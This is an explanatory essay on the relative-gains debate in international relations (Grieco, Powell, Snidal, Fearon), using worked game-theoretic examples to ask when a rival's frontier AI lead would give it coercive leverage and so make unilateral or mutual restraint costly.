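# When a frontier AI lead gives a state coercive power, and why relative-gains fears depend on it

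## Relative gains, coercion and the question a frontier AI lead raises

States sometimes refuse agreements that would benefit them because a rival would benefit more. International relations scholars call this the relative-gains problem, and they spent much of the 1980s and 1990s arguing about how common it is and what causes it. Most of their examples came from trade, money and arms control. The problem is also relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because governments may have to decide whether to stop building them while a rival continues.

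Suppose a government's own scientists urge it to halt frontier AI development because the systems are becoming dangerous. The government mostly believes them, but it has a rival that will not halt. What it risks by halting depends on what better AI would let the rival do, even if the gap between the two countries' systems is the same. If better AI would only make the rival richer and healthier, the halting state gives up some wealth and cures of its own, and it can weigh that loss against the danger avoided. If better AI would let the rival switch off the halting state's air defences or power grid, the halting state could lose territory or the freedom to run its own foreign policy.

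A frontier AI lead is the time or capability by which one state's most advanced AI systems are ahead of a rival's. A six-month lead is a larger gap in capability when systems improve fast than when they improve slowly. "A state's lead" is shorthand, since companies build most of the leading systems and a government may not find it easy to use them for its own purposes.

### Why a state would watch the gap

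A state's absolute gain from an arrangement is what it gets, and its relative gain is that amount minus what its rival gets. If a trade treaty is worth 3 to one state and 8 to its rival, the first state's absolute gain is 3 and its relative gain is −5.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that states care about both their own gains and how those gains compare with their partners', and that a state may reject a treaty that would benefit it if its partner would gain more. He wrote as a realist, from the school that treats states as single rational actors whose first concern is survival. He started from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them from one another. Under anarchy, a state has to ask what its partner will later do with the larger share. Grieco quoted Kenneth Waltz, the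 leading realist theorist of the time, for whom the insecure state's question is "Who will gain more?" If the gains split two to one, Waltz reasoned, the side with two may use the surplus to damage or destroy the side with one. Uncertainty about each other's future intentions is enough to create this concern, even if neither side has bad intentions today.

Grieco argued that all states fear falling behind, and he called them "defensive positionalists". He was answering writers who had read realism as a theory of status-seekers, each trying to get as far ahead as possible. He accepted that some states may behave that way.

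### The formula

Grieco put the idea into a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to how much a state values an outcome. With *a* for the state's own payoff and *b* for its rival's, it reads:

U = a − k(b − a)

The term in brackets is how much more the rival gains than the state does. The sensitivity coefficient, *k*, is how much the state's utility falls for each unit of that gap. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, though it is smaller between allies than between antagonists.

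The earlier treaty is worth 3 to the state and 8 to the other side, and no treaty is worth 0. With *k* = 0, the state looks only at its own payoff, so *U* = 3 and it signs. With *k* = 1, it subtracts the whole gap, so *U* = 3 − 5 = −2 and it refuses the same treaty, even though signing would have made it richer. The state switches from signing to refusing where *k* equals its own payoff *a* divided by the gap, which here is 3/5.

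A side payment can reverse this kind of refusal. Suppose the rival gives the state one unit, so that the payoffs become 4 and 7. The transfer raises the state's own payoff by one and narrows the gap by two, so at k = 1 the state's utility rises from −2 to 1 and it signs. Grieco pointed to real payments of roughly this kind. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to bring them into the European Monetary System. In a proposed Nordic economic arrangement, Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a development bank that would largely have supported Norwegian industry.

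Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two of the formula's awkward features. The first is that it is milder than Grieco's written claim that a state will turn down or limit cooperation if it thinks its partners are gaining more. If a state's payoff is 25, its partner's is 60, and *k* = 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5. Because the result is positive, the state signs, even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Only a *k* above about 0.71 blocks that deal.

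Lieshout's other complaint, which matters more for AI, is that the formula has no term for the status quo, meaning what happens if the state refuses. In his example, a state hates that an ally would gain far more from an alliance than it would, but joins because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A state can also reject a deal that favours it if it already has something better. A government that turns down restraint in AI returns to a race with its own payoffs and its own gap, not to a neutral zero, so the fair comparison is between U under the agreement and U in the race.

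The formula also doesn't match the fear it is supposed to represent. When the state is ahead, b − a is negative, so the same *k* that lowers its utility when it trails raises its utility when it leads. The formula therefore describes a status-seeker as much as a defensive positionalist. The difference between the two matters once states deal with each other more than once.

### The case for cooperation that Grieco was attacking

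Grieco was criticizing Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other "neoliberal institutionalists", who accepted that the international system is anarchic but still expected a good deal of cooperation. They saw cheating as the main obstacle. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) summarizes their reasoning. Many dealings between states resemble a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If the game is played only once, both sides cheat. But states usually meet again. Two powers can leave each other's spy satellites alone for decades because each knows that if it shot one down, it would lose its own in retaliation.

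Suppose each side gets 3 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and its victim gets 0. A state that cheats gains 2 points at once, but if the victim then withdraws cooperation for good, the cheat gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating therefore leaves the state worse off overall if it values each round more than half as much as the one before. Institutionalists call this weight on later rounds the shadow of the future, and they thought that international institutions lengthen it by making dealings regular and violations easier to spot.

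In the same game, under Grieco's formula with k = 1, honest cooperation still yields 3, since there is no gap. A successful cheat is now worth 5 + 5 = 10, because the formula rewards being ahead, so the temptation to cheat grows from 2 to 7. Cooperation survives only if each round counts for at least seven ninths as much as the round before. Relative-gains concerns can therefore make a bargain harder to enforce even when it splits the benefits evenly. But this result depends on the formula's reward for being ahead. If states fear falling behind but get no extra satisfaction from leading, the temptation stays at 2 and the threshold at one half, while the victim's payoff for one round of misplaced trust drops from 0 to −5.

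For repeated play to sustain cooperation, the cheated side must also be able to retaliate. Steven Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, notes that once either player is able to eliminate its opponent, the two are playing a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. The satellite bargain holds because each power can still shoot down the other's satellites. A state that could disable its rival's satellites and anti-satellite weapons within the same hour would not need to worry about later rounds. Elimination is an extreme case, however, and a state with a large advantage would more likely use that advantage to make demands.

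### Coercion

Coercion is getting another state to act, or to refrain from acting, by threatening to harm it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), still the usual starting point, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from taking something by force. A state that wants an island can land troops and occupy it, or it can threaten to bomb the owner's ports unless its garrison leaves. A strong enough landing force can take the island whatever the owner decides, but the threat works only if the owner gives in. The owner will do so only if it expects to be bombed if it refuses and spared if it complies.

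A state might use an AI lead for force or for coercion. It uses force if it wrecks a rival's radar network with a cyberattack, and coercion if it shows that it could do so and then asks for a concession. The two are connected because a threat is easier to believe when the state making it can carry it out with little harm to itself.

Schelling also divided coercion into deterrence and compellence, a word he coined. Deterrence aims to stop another state from doing something it has not yet done, such as sending its fleet into a strait. Compellence aims to make it do something, such as withdrawing a fleet that is already there. He thought compellence was usually harder. A state that deters can make its threat and wait for the other side to act, but a state that compels has to act first or set a deadline, and its target has to give way in public.

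A state behind in AI may have reason to fear even a rival that gets better only at deterrence, not compellence. The rival can seize an island first and then deter anyone from taking it back, and the loser is no better off because the second step counts as deterrence. The distinction still matters because it takes a good deal more evidence to show that a lead would let the leader dictate terms than to show that it would make the leader hard to attack.

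### Unilateral and mutual restraint

Unilateral restraint means that a state gives up frontier AI development while its rival continues, whereas mutual restraint means that both give it up. The scientists in the opening example were asking for unilateral restraint, and the government worried about *b*: the rival keeps everything it would have gained anyway and adds an uncontested lead.

Mutual restraint removes that worry but brings others. Each side may suspect the other of cheating, the problem that concerns institutionalists. The two sides also have to agree on where to stop, which can be hard. Fearon argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins with bargaining over which of many possible deals to adopt, and only then becomes a matter of enforcement. A long shadow of the future helps with enforcement, but it can also make states bargain harder and hold out longer, because they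 expect to live with the terms for a long time. A freeze on AI at today's capabilities would preserve whatever lead exists on the day of signing, perhaps for decades, so the state in front will like that date better than the state behind.

### What sets the coefficient?

In Grieco's terms, whether a government should accept either kind of restraint depends on *k*, but he did not fully explain what determines *k*. He compared it with the coefficient in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races that measures how strongly one state's fear of another makes it match the other's weapons. The comparison suggests that *k* rises with fear of attack. The institutionalists thought relative gains mattered in fewer cases. By Grieco's account, Keohane expected them to obstruct cooperation only where states pursue "positional goods" such as status, and Charles Lipson only in security relationships.

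Some of Grieco's own cases do not fit a pure fear of attack. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then dropped its opposition as it grew less worried about getting a satisfactory share of the gains alongside Sweden. Yet Norway and Sweden are a standard example of a security community, a group of states with real assurance that they will not fight one another. Either *k* can be above zero where war is out of the question, or Norway feared that its own industries would lose outright, which is a concern about absolute gains. The case is described in too little detail to tell which.

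Anarchy does not explain the differences either. Miller argues that a constant cannot explain something that varies. No authority stands above Norway and Sweden, and none stood above the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Americans and Soviets worried more about each other's gains. Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), tied concern about relative gains to usable force, meaning force that a state expects to gain more than it loses by using. Grieco called the model constructive but replied, in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), that it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

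Two governments could agree on how many months separate their best AI systems, and on what each country would earn from them, but reach opposite conclusions about restraint because one puts *k* near zero and the other puts it well above one. The question is therefore what determines *k*.

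## Powell's model: how usable force makes a rival's gain dangerous

Powell, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model in 1991 in which two states always care only about their own absolute payoffs. Only their constraints change, above all how much fighting would reduce those payoffs. When that loss is too large for fighting to be worthwhile, the states can cooperate roughly as institutionalists expect. When it is small enough, they pass up agreements that would have made both of them richer, as realists expect. Powell concluded that many of the differences between the two schools are special cases of a single model.

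The worked version below follows his argument step by step, but its payoffs are illustrative rather than his own.

### Cooperation with a known last round

Two states, A and B, trade for two periods. In each period, both choose at the same time whether to open the market, impose a tariff, or close the border. The payoffs for one period are as follows, with A's first.

| | B opens | B imposes a tariff | B closes |
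|---|---|---|---|
| **A opens** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A imposes a tariff** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A closes** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the states could not close their borders, this would be a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, and they would not cooperate. In the second and last period, each state does better by imposing a tariff whatever the other does, and it cannot be punished later. Both states know this from the start, so cooperating in the first period would not change what happens in the second, and both impose tariffs immediately.

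*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this unravelling with the chain-store paradox, which Reinhard Selten described in 1978. A chain store faces a potential competitor in each of twenty markets, one after another. It wants a reputation for fighting newcomers, but in the last market it has no later competitor to deter, so it will share that market. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth market would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

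The option of closing the border lets the two states escape this trap because it gives the last period two stable outcomes. Neither state gains by doing anything else if both expect tariffs, and neither can restart trade alone if both expect a closed border. They can therefore make the second period depend on the first, with tariffs if both opened and closure if either cheated. A state that opens earns 5 and then 3, for a total of 8, while one that cheats earns 6 and then 0, so opening is better even though the game lasts only two periods. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna's *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), which Powell cites, is a general treatment of games with a fixed end.

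This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Closing the border hurts the victim as well as the cheat, and after the cheating, both would do better to return to tariffs and earn 3. If the cheat expects its victim to relent, cheating brings 6 + 3 = 9, and the agreement collapses even without a threat of force. Cooperation also fails if both states expect tariffs from the start, because each will then impose them.

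### The option to attack

If either state can now attack between the two periods, after both have seen what the other gained, wealth matters because it can buy weapons. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a teaching page, explains that a state can spend its surplus on things like schools and health care or on military technology.

Suppose equal gains in period one leave each side with an even chance of winning a war, and each unit of advantage adds ten percentage points to the leader's chance. The winner takes over both economies and runs them as one open market, which is worth 10 in the second period, while the loser gets nothing. If they fight, each side also bears the cost of force, *c*.

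If A imposes a tariff while B opens, A gains 6 and B gains 2. The gap of 4 gives A a 90% chance of winning, so an attack is worth 9 − *c* to A, or −1 when the cost *c* is 10. A therefore prefers to accept a closed border, and B can carry out its punishment. Because A gets 6 in total by cheating and 8 by cooperating, the agreement holds.

If fighting reduces A's payoff by 4, the attack is worth 5. A can cheat, attack and expect 6 + 5 = 11, more than the 8 it would get by cooperating. B would like to punish A by closing its border, but it has only one chance in ten of surviving to do so. B can foresee this, so it will not open its market. Both states impose tariffs in both periods and get 6 each, instead of the 8 each would get by cooperating.

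The dividing line is a cost of 7, at which cheating and then attacking brings exactly 8. Neither state values being ahead for its own sake, so both would have a *k* of zero in Grieco's formula. B refuses to open its market because A could cheat and then use the gains to attack.

### Refusing an honest deal

Grieco also worried about partners that keep every promise and still come out stronger. To isolate that problem, we can replace the first period with a one-time technology exchange in which neither side can cheat. The exchange is worth 5 to A and 7 to B. Without it, each side earns 3 from ordinary trade under tariffs. In the second period, each state earns 3 unless one attacks.

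The exchange puts B ahead by 2 and gives it a 70% chance of winning a war. An attack is then worth 7 − *c* to B and peace is worth 3, so B attacks if *c*, the cost of war, is below 4. A can foresee this when it decides whether to sign.

| Cost of force | Would B attack after the deal? | A's total with the deal | A's total without it | A's decision | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Yes | 5.5 | 6 | Refuses | 1.25 |
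| 3 | Yes | 5 | 6 | Refuses | 1.5 |
| 3.5 | Yes | 4.5 | 6 | Refuses | 1.75 |
| 5 | No | 8 | 6 | Signs | 0 |

The last column expresses A's behaviour in Grieco's terms by dividing the loss A expects in the second period because B is ahead by the gap of 2. An observer who did not know the cost of war would conclude that A cares a great deal about relative gains in the first three rows and not at all in the fourth, though A wants the same thing in every row.

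The implied *k* rises with the cost of war until that cost reaches 4, and then drops to zero. As long as B is willing to attack, a more destructive war would hurt A more, so A has more to fear from B's lead. Once war is too destructive for B to attack, A no longer has reason to fear that lead. Below a cost of 2, the states would fight even if they were equal, and the deal would only change each side's odds of winning.

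Grieco's formula also misses that small gaps can be harmless, because it lowers A's utility for every fraction by which A trails. At a cost of 3, B will attack only if its lead is greater than 1. If B gives A half a unit, the payoffs become 5.5 for A and 6.5 for B, so B no longer has a reason to attack and A signs. B is willing to do this because it ends up with 9.5 in total, compared with 6 without a deal.

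In Powell's model, a state also loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. When the cost of fighting is 3, a state that trails by 2 loses 3 in the second period because it expects to be attacked. A state that leads by 2 gains only 1, because its lead makes war worthwhile and it bears the cost of fighting. This fits Grieco's description of states as defensive positionalists better than his own formula does.

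Finally, B's strength also hurts B, because it keeps B from making a credible promise of peace. If A believed such a promise, the original deal would leave A with 8 and B with 10, which is better for both than no deal. But after the exchange, attacking is worth 4 to B and peace is worth 3, so B would break the promise, and under anarchy no one can make B keep it.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested a related situation in an experiment. A rising power made an offer, and a declining power either accepted it or fought. The odds of winning then shifted towards the rising power, and the two bargained again. The declining power went to war less often when the shift was smaller or when the rising power could commit itself. High fighting costs almost eliminated these wars for some of the rising power's opening offers. Unlike in the game above, the declining power strikes before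 the shift, and the players were people playing for experimental stakes rather than governments. Still, they responded to the size of the shift and to commitment in the direction Powell's reasoning would suggest.

### An effect that looks like a preference

Powell complained that realists and institutionalists had each given states different goals and then argued about which goals were right. No observation could settle that argument, because each side had assumed its answer. Miller, in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains the complaint with a comparison to economics. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both maximize profit, and they attribute the monopolist's higher price to the market it faces.

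In *Anarchy in international relations theory*, a review of two books from the debate, Powell (1994) suggested that Grieco's utility function might be a reduced form, a formula that summarizes the result of a process without showing the process. The implied *k* in the table above is a reduced form in this sense. It describes A's choices correctly as long as the cost of force and the odds of winning stay the same, but it cannot predict what A will do when they change.

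Powell doubted that Grieco saw the function this way. Grieco had written that a state's utility function must contain one term for absolute gains and another for relative gains. Powell replied that this may be true of a particular model but not of all models. The two-period game is a counterexample, since its states act as if they cared about relative gains even though their utility functions contain no term for them.

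The review also distinguishes between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions. A state may prefer the action of blocking a treaty because it prefers the outcome in which it is safe and rich. Powell thought that theorists conflated the two partly because they relied heavily on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game cheating is best whatever the other player does, so knowing what a player wants is enough to know what it will do. The distinction matters when a state's best move depends on what it expects its rival to do, as A's best move depends on whether it expects B to attack.

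Powell warned against pushing the distinction between outcomes and policy choices too far, because an outcome in one game can be a policy choice in a larger one. For example, a bigger share of the gains from trade is an outcome if trade is the whole game, but it becomes a means of winning if the states have a chance to fight afterwards.

When a government rejects a deal that favours its rival, it is hard to tell from that refusal alone whether it fears attack or simply wants to be ahead. Officials may describe either motive in the language of national security. The two motives should lead to different behaviour when the consequences of using force change while the rivalry continues. If an attack becomes suicidal, a state that feared attack, as in Powell's model, should worry less about its rival's economic gains, while a state that wants to be ahead for its own sake should keep resisting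 them.

Miller also raises an objection to the whole framing, which he credits to the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. On this view, when two states bargain over something worth fighting for, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, so all gains are relative. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. India may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but it got less than it wanted, and China kept what it held.

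The distinction is still useful, even though Wagner is right about the border, because trade can make both countries richer even when they are rivals over territory. In the two-period game, the states can increase what they have in period one, and the danger comes from a later fight in which one side takes everything. A state therefore has to consider both the wealth it could gain and what its partner might do with the partner's share.

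### Grieco's objection and Snidal's result

Grieco, Powell and the political scientist Duncan Snidal debated these points in print in 1993. They agreed that relative gains matter more in some settings than in others, but disagreed about why. Grieco's main objection to Powell was that the cost of force could not be the only thing that makes a state sensitive to its rival's gains.

Grieco's 1988 article already suggested that two factors could affect how much a state worries about a partner's relative gains. These were whether the partner is an ally or an antagonist, and uncertainty about its future intentions. Many realists still reason this way. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, even realists who worry about relative capabilities expect states to give them more weight when facing a powerful and antagonistic rival.

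Both candidate explanations fit fairly easily into Powell's framework, and neither assumes that a government values being ahead for its own sake. An ally might gain little from conquering its partner, or suffer serious political damage for trying, and either would make an attack less attractive. The model can represent doubt about a partner's future intentions as a probability that the partner will one day be willing to fight.

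Powell's model has more trouble explaining worries about relative gains when nobody expects a war, such as Norway's worries about Sweden. Americans also worried about Japan's industrial gains in the 1980s, although Japan was an ally that relied on the United States for much of its defence. If fear of attack were the only source of concern, Washington should have been fairly relaxed about those gains. Michael Mastanduno's 1991 article on the American response, *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, is among the works cited in the exchange.

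One possible answer is that force is only one way to exploit an advantage. A state that gains more from trade might use its stronger industries to drive a partner's firms out of business, or threaten to cut off supplies. The two-period game would still apply, with the cost of economic punishment replacing the cost of war. But a model of force does not establish this extension, and the extension cannot explain why a government would want to be ahead for status.

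Powell's reply concerned the value of making different assumptions about preferences and constraints. He and Snidal both presented their work as part of a theory that combines elements of realism and institutionalism. That is more modest than claiming that the cost of force explains every case, and it only partly answers Grieco's objection. The model shows that usable force is enough to produce concern about relative gains, but not that it is the only possible cause.

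In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) challenged the realist argument on different grounds. He found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less among three or more. For example, a deal that puts A behind B may also put both ahead of C. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal responded with an additional proof that his central result did not depend on them.

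### How much rests on the assumptions

The cost of force matters in the two-period game only because gains turn into military strength. Suppose each unit of advantage added two percentage points to the chance of winning, instead of the ten assumed in the earlier examples. Cheating and then attacking would be worthwhile only at costs below 3.8, compared with 7 before. The honest exchange of technology would frighten A only at costs between 2 and 2.4, rather than between 2 and 4. A rival's lead in frontier AI could therefore be harmless either because it does little to improve the rival's odds in a conflict or because the conflict would cost the rival too much whatever its odds.

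The cost of fighting may not stay fixed. *The Costs of Conflict* describes the usual reasoning that spending more on arms makes an armed peace more expensive and conflict more likely. That reasoning assumes that a war's destructiveness does not depend on how heavily the two sides are armed. If more weapons make war more destructive, they also give both sides a reason to avoid it. In the game above, B could improve its odds by spending its gains on weapons, but if A armed in response, attacking could become too destructive for B's lead to be of any use.

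*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found, in a bargaining game, that the probability of conflict sometimes rises and sometimes falls as its cost increases. This may be partly because a state can provoke its rival more boldly when both would dread a war, since it expects the rival to back down. The paper also found that when the cost of conflict is low and striking first is a large advantage, aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. Powell's two regimes are useful as extremes, but a government between them should not assume that every increase in the cost of war makes it safer.

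Cooperation can also be partial. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. Their weapons can deter an attack or take territory, and also affect who gets their way in other disputes. The states can limit their military competition, but only up to what Fearon calls a "war constraint", which arises within the model from their own choices. Usable force thus limits how far the states can cooperate, whereas in the two-period game it prevents cooperation altogether.

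In the examples so far, A knows what an attack would cost B. Suppose instead that A must decide whether to exchange technology before it knows whether that cost will be 3 or 5. If it is 3, B will attack and A will end up with 5. If it is 5, A will get 8. Without the deal A gets 6 either way, so it refuses only if it thinks the lower cost is more than two-thirds likely.

That high threshold depends on treating conquest as only a loss of income. Suppose A also values its independence at 20, while B places no such value on its own. A's expected total if B attacks falls from 5 to −9, because A has a 70% chance of being conquered. A will now refuse the deal if it thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that force will be cheap. A government can therefore be highly sensitive to its rival's gains even if it believes the rival will probably never be able to use them.

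A longer future can also make cooperation harder to sustain if a cheat can eliminate its victim. Institutionalists expected it to help, because a cheat would have more to lose, but a cheat that can conquer its victim also has more to win. Suppose that *n* rounds of the trade game follow the chance to attack, with no discounting. Continued cooperation pays each state 5 in every round but the last, when it pays 3, while a successful conqueror collects 10 in every round. Cheating and then attacking now beats cooperation whenever the cost of force is below 4*n* + 3. That threshold is 7 with one round left, as before, and 43 with ten, so the cost of force must be higher to deter cheating when the states expect more rounds together.

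This reversal assumes that war settles the conflict for good. If the loser can recover and retaliate, concern about the future again discourages an attack. It also assumes that the leading state can only attack its rival or leave it alone, but a state that could win a war might get much of what it wants by threatening one.

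## How much a lead can extract: a threshold calculation

How much a state can get by threatening war depends on how well it would do in a war and how well it is doing already. International relations scholars usually analyse such threats with the bargaining model of war, whose standard version was set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). Two states want to divide something, such as a territory, and either can fight for all of it instead. War is a lottery in which each state has some chance of taking everything, and both suffer losses whoever wins.

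In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Neither should accept less than that, and both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting. These splits form the bargaining range. If state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two states *cA* and *cB* as fractions of the prize, A's share can lie anywhere between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*. The range is as wide as the sum of the two costs, because that is what the states save by not fighting.

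Fearon concluded that one cannot explain a war just by showing that a state expected to profit from it. Even a state nearly certain to win would do better to receive its expected winnings in a settlement, without fighting. He assumed that neither side likes to gamble on winning or losing everything, and that the states can divide the prize finely enough. He thought few disputes are by nature too hard to divide, since states can add money or other issues to a deal. Princes once bought and sold land, and Mafia families apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

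Rational states can still fight for two main reasons. First, each may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a motive to exaggerate. If both people in the example were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Second, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, particularly when power is shifting.

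When a rival gets stronger, the whole bargaining range moves in its favour. A state that falls behind might therefore have to accept worse terms even if it is never attacked.

### When a threat is credible

Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) added a status quo to the model. Two states already hold shares of a territory and take turns proposing a new division. The state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. If both states know all the relevant facts, bargaining in this model never ends in war. A state can extract a concession only if it would do better by fighting than by keeping its present share.

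Powell was addressing an old dispute over whether peace is safer when power is even or when one side is far stronger. One school thought an imbalance was safer because the stronger side would not need to fight and the weaker side would not dare to. Powell pointed out that the stronger side will also demand more. In his model, the risk of war depends on the gap between each state's power and its share of the benefits. When that gap is small, neither state would gain enough from force to make war worthwhile, even if one is much more powerful. This may be one reason why, as Powell found, statistical studies of power and war have reached conflicting results.

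The same reasoning applies to a lead in frontier AI. A state that has long been dominant, and already has most of what it could win by fighting, has little to gain from threatening war. A lead is more dangerous when it raises a state's power well above its present share.

### The threshold

The illustrative calculation below is based on the bargaining model and uses invented numbers. Neither Fearon nor Powell published it in this form.

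Two rivals split a stake *V* equally, where the stake is the value of everything they could divide by bargaining or fighting. They start with even odds in a war. One of them then gains a lead that raises its chance of winning to ½ + Δ. Using force would cost the leader *c*, including the damage from the rival's retaliation. The leader's two options are worth:

Fighting: (½ + Δ)*V* − *c*

Keeping the present division: ½*V*

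Fighting is better for the leader only if Δ*V* > *c*, where Δ*V* is what the lead adds to its expected winnings and *c* is the losses it would suffer by fighting. Otherwise, the state behind can ignore the threat, because carrying it out would leave the leader worse off.

If the inequality holds, suppose the state behind makes a single offer that the leader can accept or answer with force. The state behind will concede just enough to make the leader willing to keep the peace. That amount is the coercive transfer:

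*T* = max(0, Δ*V* − *c*)

Let *V* = 100 and Δ = 0.4, so that the leader has a 90% chance of winning. If the leader would lose 50 by using force, fighting is worth 90 − 50 = 40 to it, less than the 50 it already has, so *T* = 0. With the same lead, if it would lose only 10 by using force, fighting is worth 80, and the state behind has to concede 30.

The lagging state is better off conceding than fighting. After giving up 30, it still has 20. A war would give it a 10% chance of winning 100, which is worth 10 before subtracting its own losses.

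A lead cannot raise the leader's chance of winning above 100%, so Δ cannot exceed ½. If using force would cost the leader half the stake or more, no improvement in its odds can make the threat credible. In the example with a cost of 50, even certain victory would leave the leader with 100 − 50 = 50, which it already has. A lead could still matter if it lowered the cost, for instance by letting the leader destroy the weapons its rival would retaliate with. Reducing *c* from 50 to 10 at 90% odds raises *T* from 0 to 30, while raising the odds from 90% to 100% at a cost of 50 leaves *T* at 0. Assessing an AI lead therefore requires estimating its effect on retaliation as well as on the odds of winning.

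The credibility of a threat also depends on the size of the stake. Fearon noted that costs in the model are relative to what a state could gain, so if the prize is small, they can be large even when a war would do little damage. With Δ = 0.4 and *c* = 10, the leader can credibly threaten war over a stake of 100 but not over a fishing ground worth 20, where its lead adds only 8 to its expected winnings, less than *c*.

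If the leader already holds a share *q* of the stake and would win with probability *p*, the transfer becomes max(0, (*p* − *q*)*V* − *c*). A leader with 90% odds, a cost of 10 and 70% of the stake can extract 10 rather than 30. A risk-averse leader can extract even less, because it will accept less than its average winnings to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

### Who makes the offer

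So far the lagging state has made the offer, which lets it keep everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If the leader instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it can leave its rival with only what the rival would get by fighting.

Suppose the trailing state would lose 5 by fighting, whether or not it wins. With a 10% chance of winning 100, it expects 10 − 5 = 5 from a war. The leader can therefore demand 95 and leave it with 5, a transfer of 45 from the 50 it held before.

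| Leader's cost of force | Fighting is worth, to the leader | Transfer if the state behind makes the offer | Transfer if the leader makes the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 55 | 5 | 45 |
| 20 | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| 10 | 80 | 30 | 45 |

The threshold is the same whoever makes the offer, because a leader that would be worse off fighting cannot credibly threaten its rival. Above the threshold, the transfer rises gradually from zero if the trailing state makes the offer. If the leader makes it, the transfer jumps from zero to about 45 as soon as the threat becomes credible, and stays there as the leader's costs fall further.

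Real negotiations probably fall between the two, since both sides can make and refuse proposals. The formula *T* = Δ*V* − *c* is therefore a low estimate of what a usable lead can extract. A government that thinks its rival is just below the threshold has more to fear from a small further gain by the rival if the rival would set the terms.

The state behind may also misjudge the leader's costs. Suppose it knows that the leader would win 90% of the time, but not whether force would cost the leader 10 or 30. If it concedes 30, either type of leader will accept, and the state behind keeps 20. If it concedes 10, only a leader with high costs will accept. The state behind then keeps 40 if the leader accepts, but faces a war worth 5 to it if the leader refuses. Conceding 10 has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance that the leader has low costs is below 4/7, or about 57%. A rational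 government might therefore knowingly accept a substantial risk of war.

If the leader's odds were 70%, the state behind would take that kind of gamble only when the chance of facing a low-cost leader was below 40%. At odds of 60% or less, neither type of leader would attack, so there would be no gamble. This matches Powell's finding that, when states are unsure of each other's willingness to fight, the risk of war generally grows with the gap between power and benefits.

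A concession may last only as long as the lead that produced it. Suppose the state behind gives up 30 and is left with 20, but later catches up, making the odds even again. After losses of 5 from fighting, a war is now worth 45 to it. It can therefore credibly threaten to fight, and the former leader has to hand back 25 of the 30 to prevent a war. A temporary lead in AI might therefore produce only a temporary gain, unless the leader uses it to take something that affects later bargaining, such as strategic territory or the factories its rival would need to catch up. A state that is behind should be most reluctant to make those concessions.

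### Recovering Grieco's coefficient

The threshold also gives a value for *k* in Grieco's formula. As before, *a* is the state's own gain from an agreement and *b* is its rival's. Suppose each unit of the gap between them raises the rival's chance of winning a war by *m*, so that Δ = *m*(*b* − *a*). The state's total payoff is what it gains minus what it later has to concede:

*U* = *a* − max(0, *mV*(*b* − *a*) − *c*)

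Below the threshold, the second term is zero and the state cares only about its own gain, so *k* = 0. Above the threshold, each further unit of the gap lowers the state's payoff by *mV*, so *k* = *mV*.

Suppose *V* = 100 and each unit of the gap adds two percentage points to the rival's chance of winning, so *m* = 0.02. Above the threshold, *k* is 2. The threshold is a gap of *c*/*mV*, which is 5 when force costs the rival 10. When force costs the rival 50, the gap would have to exceed 25, but the rival is already certain to win at 25, so the state never has a reason to worry about the gap.

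The treaty from the earlier discussion of Grieco is worth 3 to one state and 8 to its rival. The gap of 5 raises the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which adds 10 to its expected winnings. If force costs the rival 10 or more, the state behind concedes nothing afterwards and should sign. If force costs the rival 4, the state behind will have to concede 6 to keep the peace, so it ends up with −3 and should refuse. Signing leaves it better off only if force costs the rival more than 7, because at 7 the later concession of 3 cancels the gain from the treaty.

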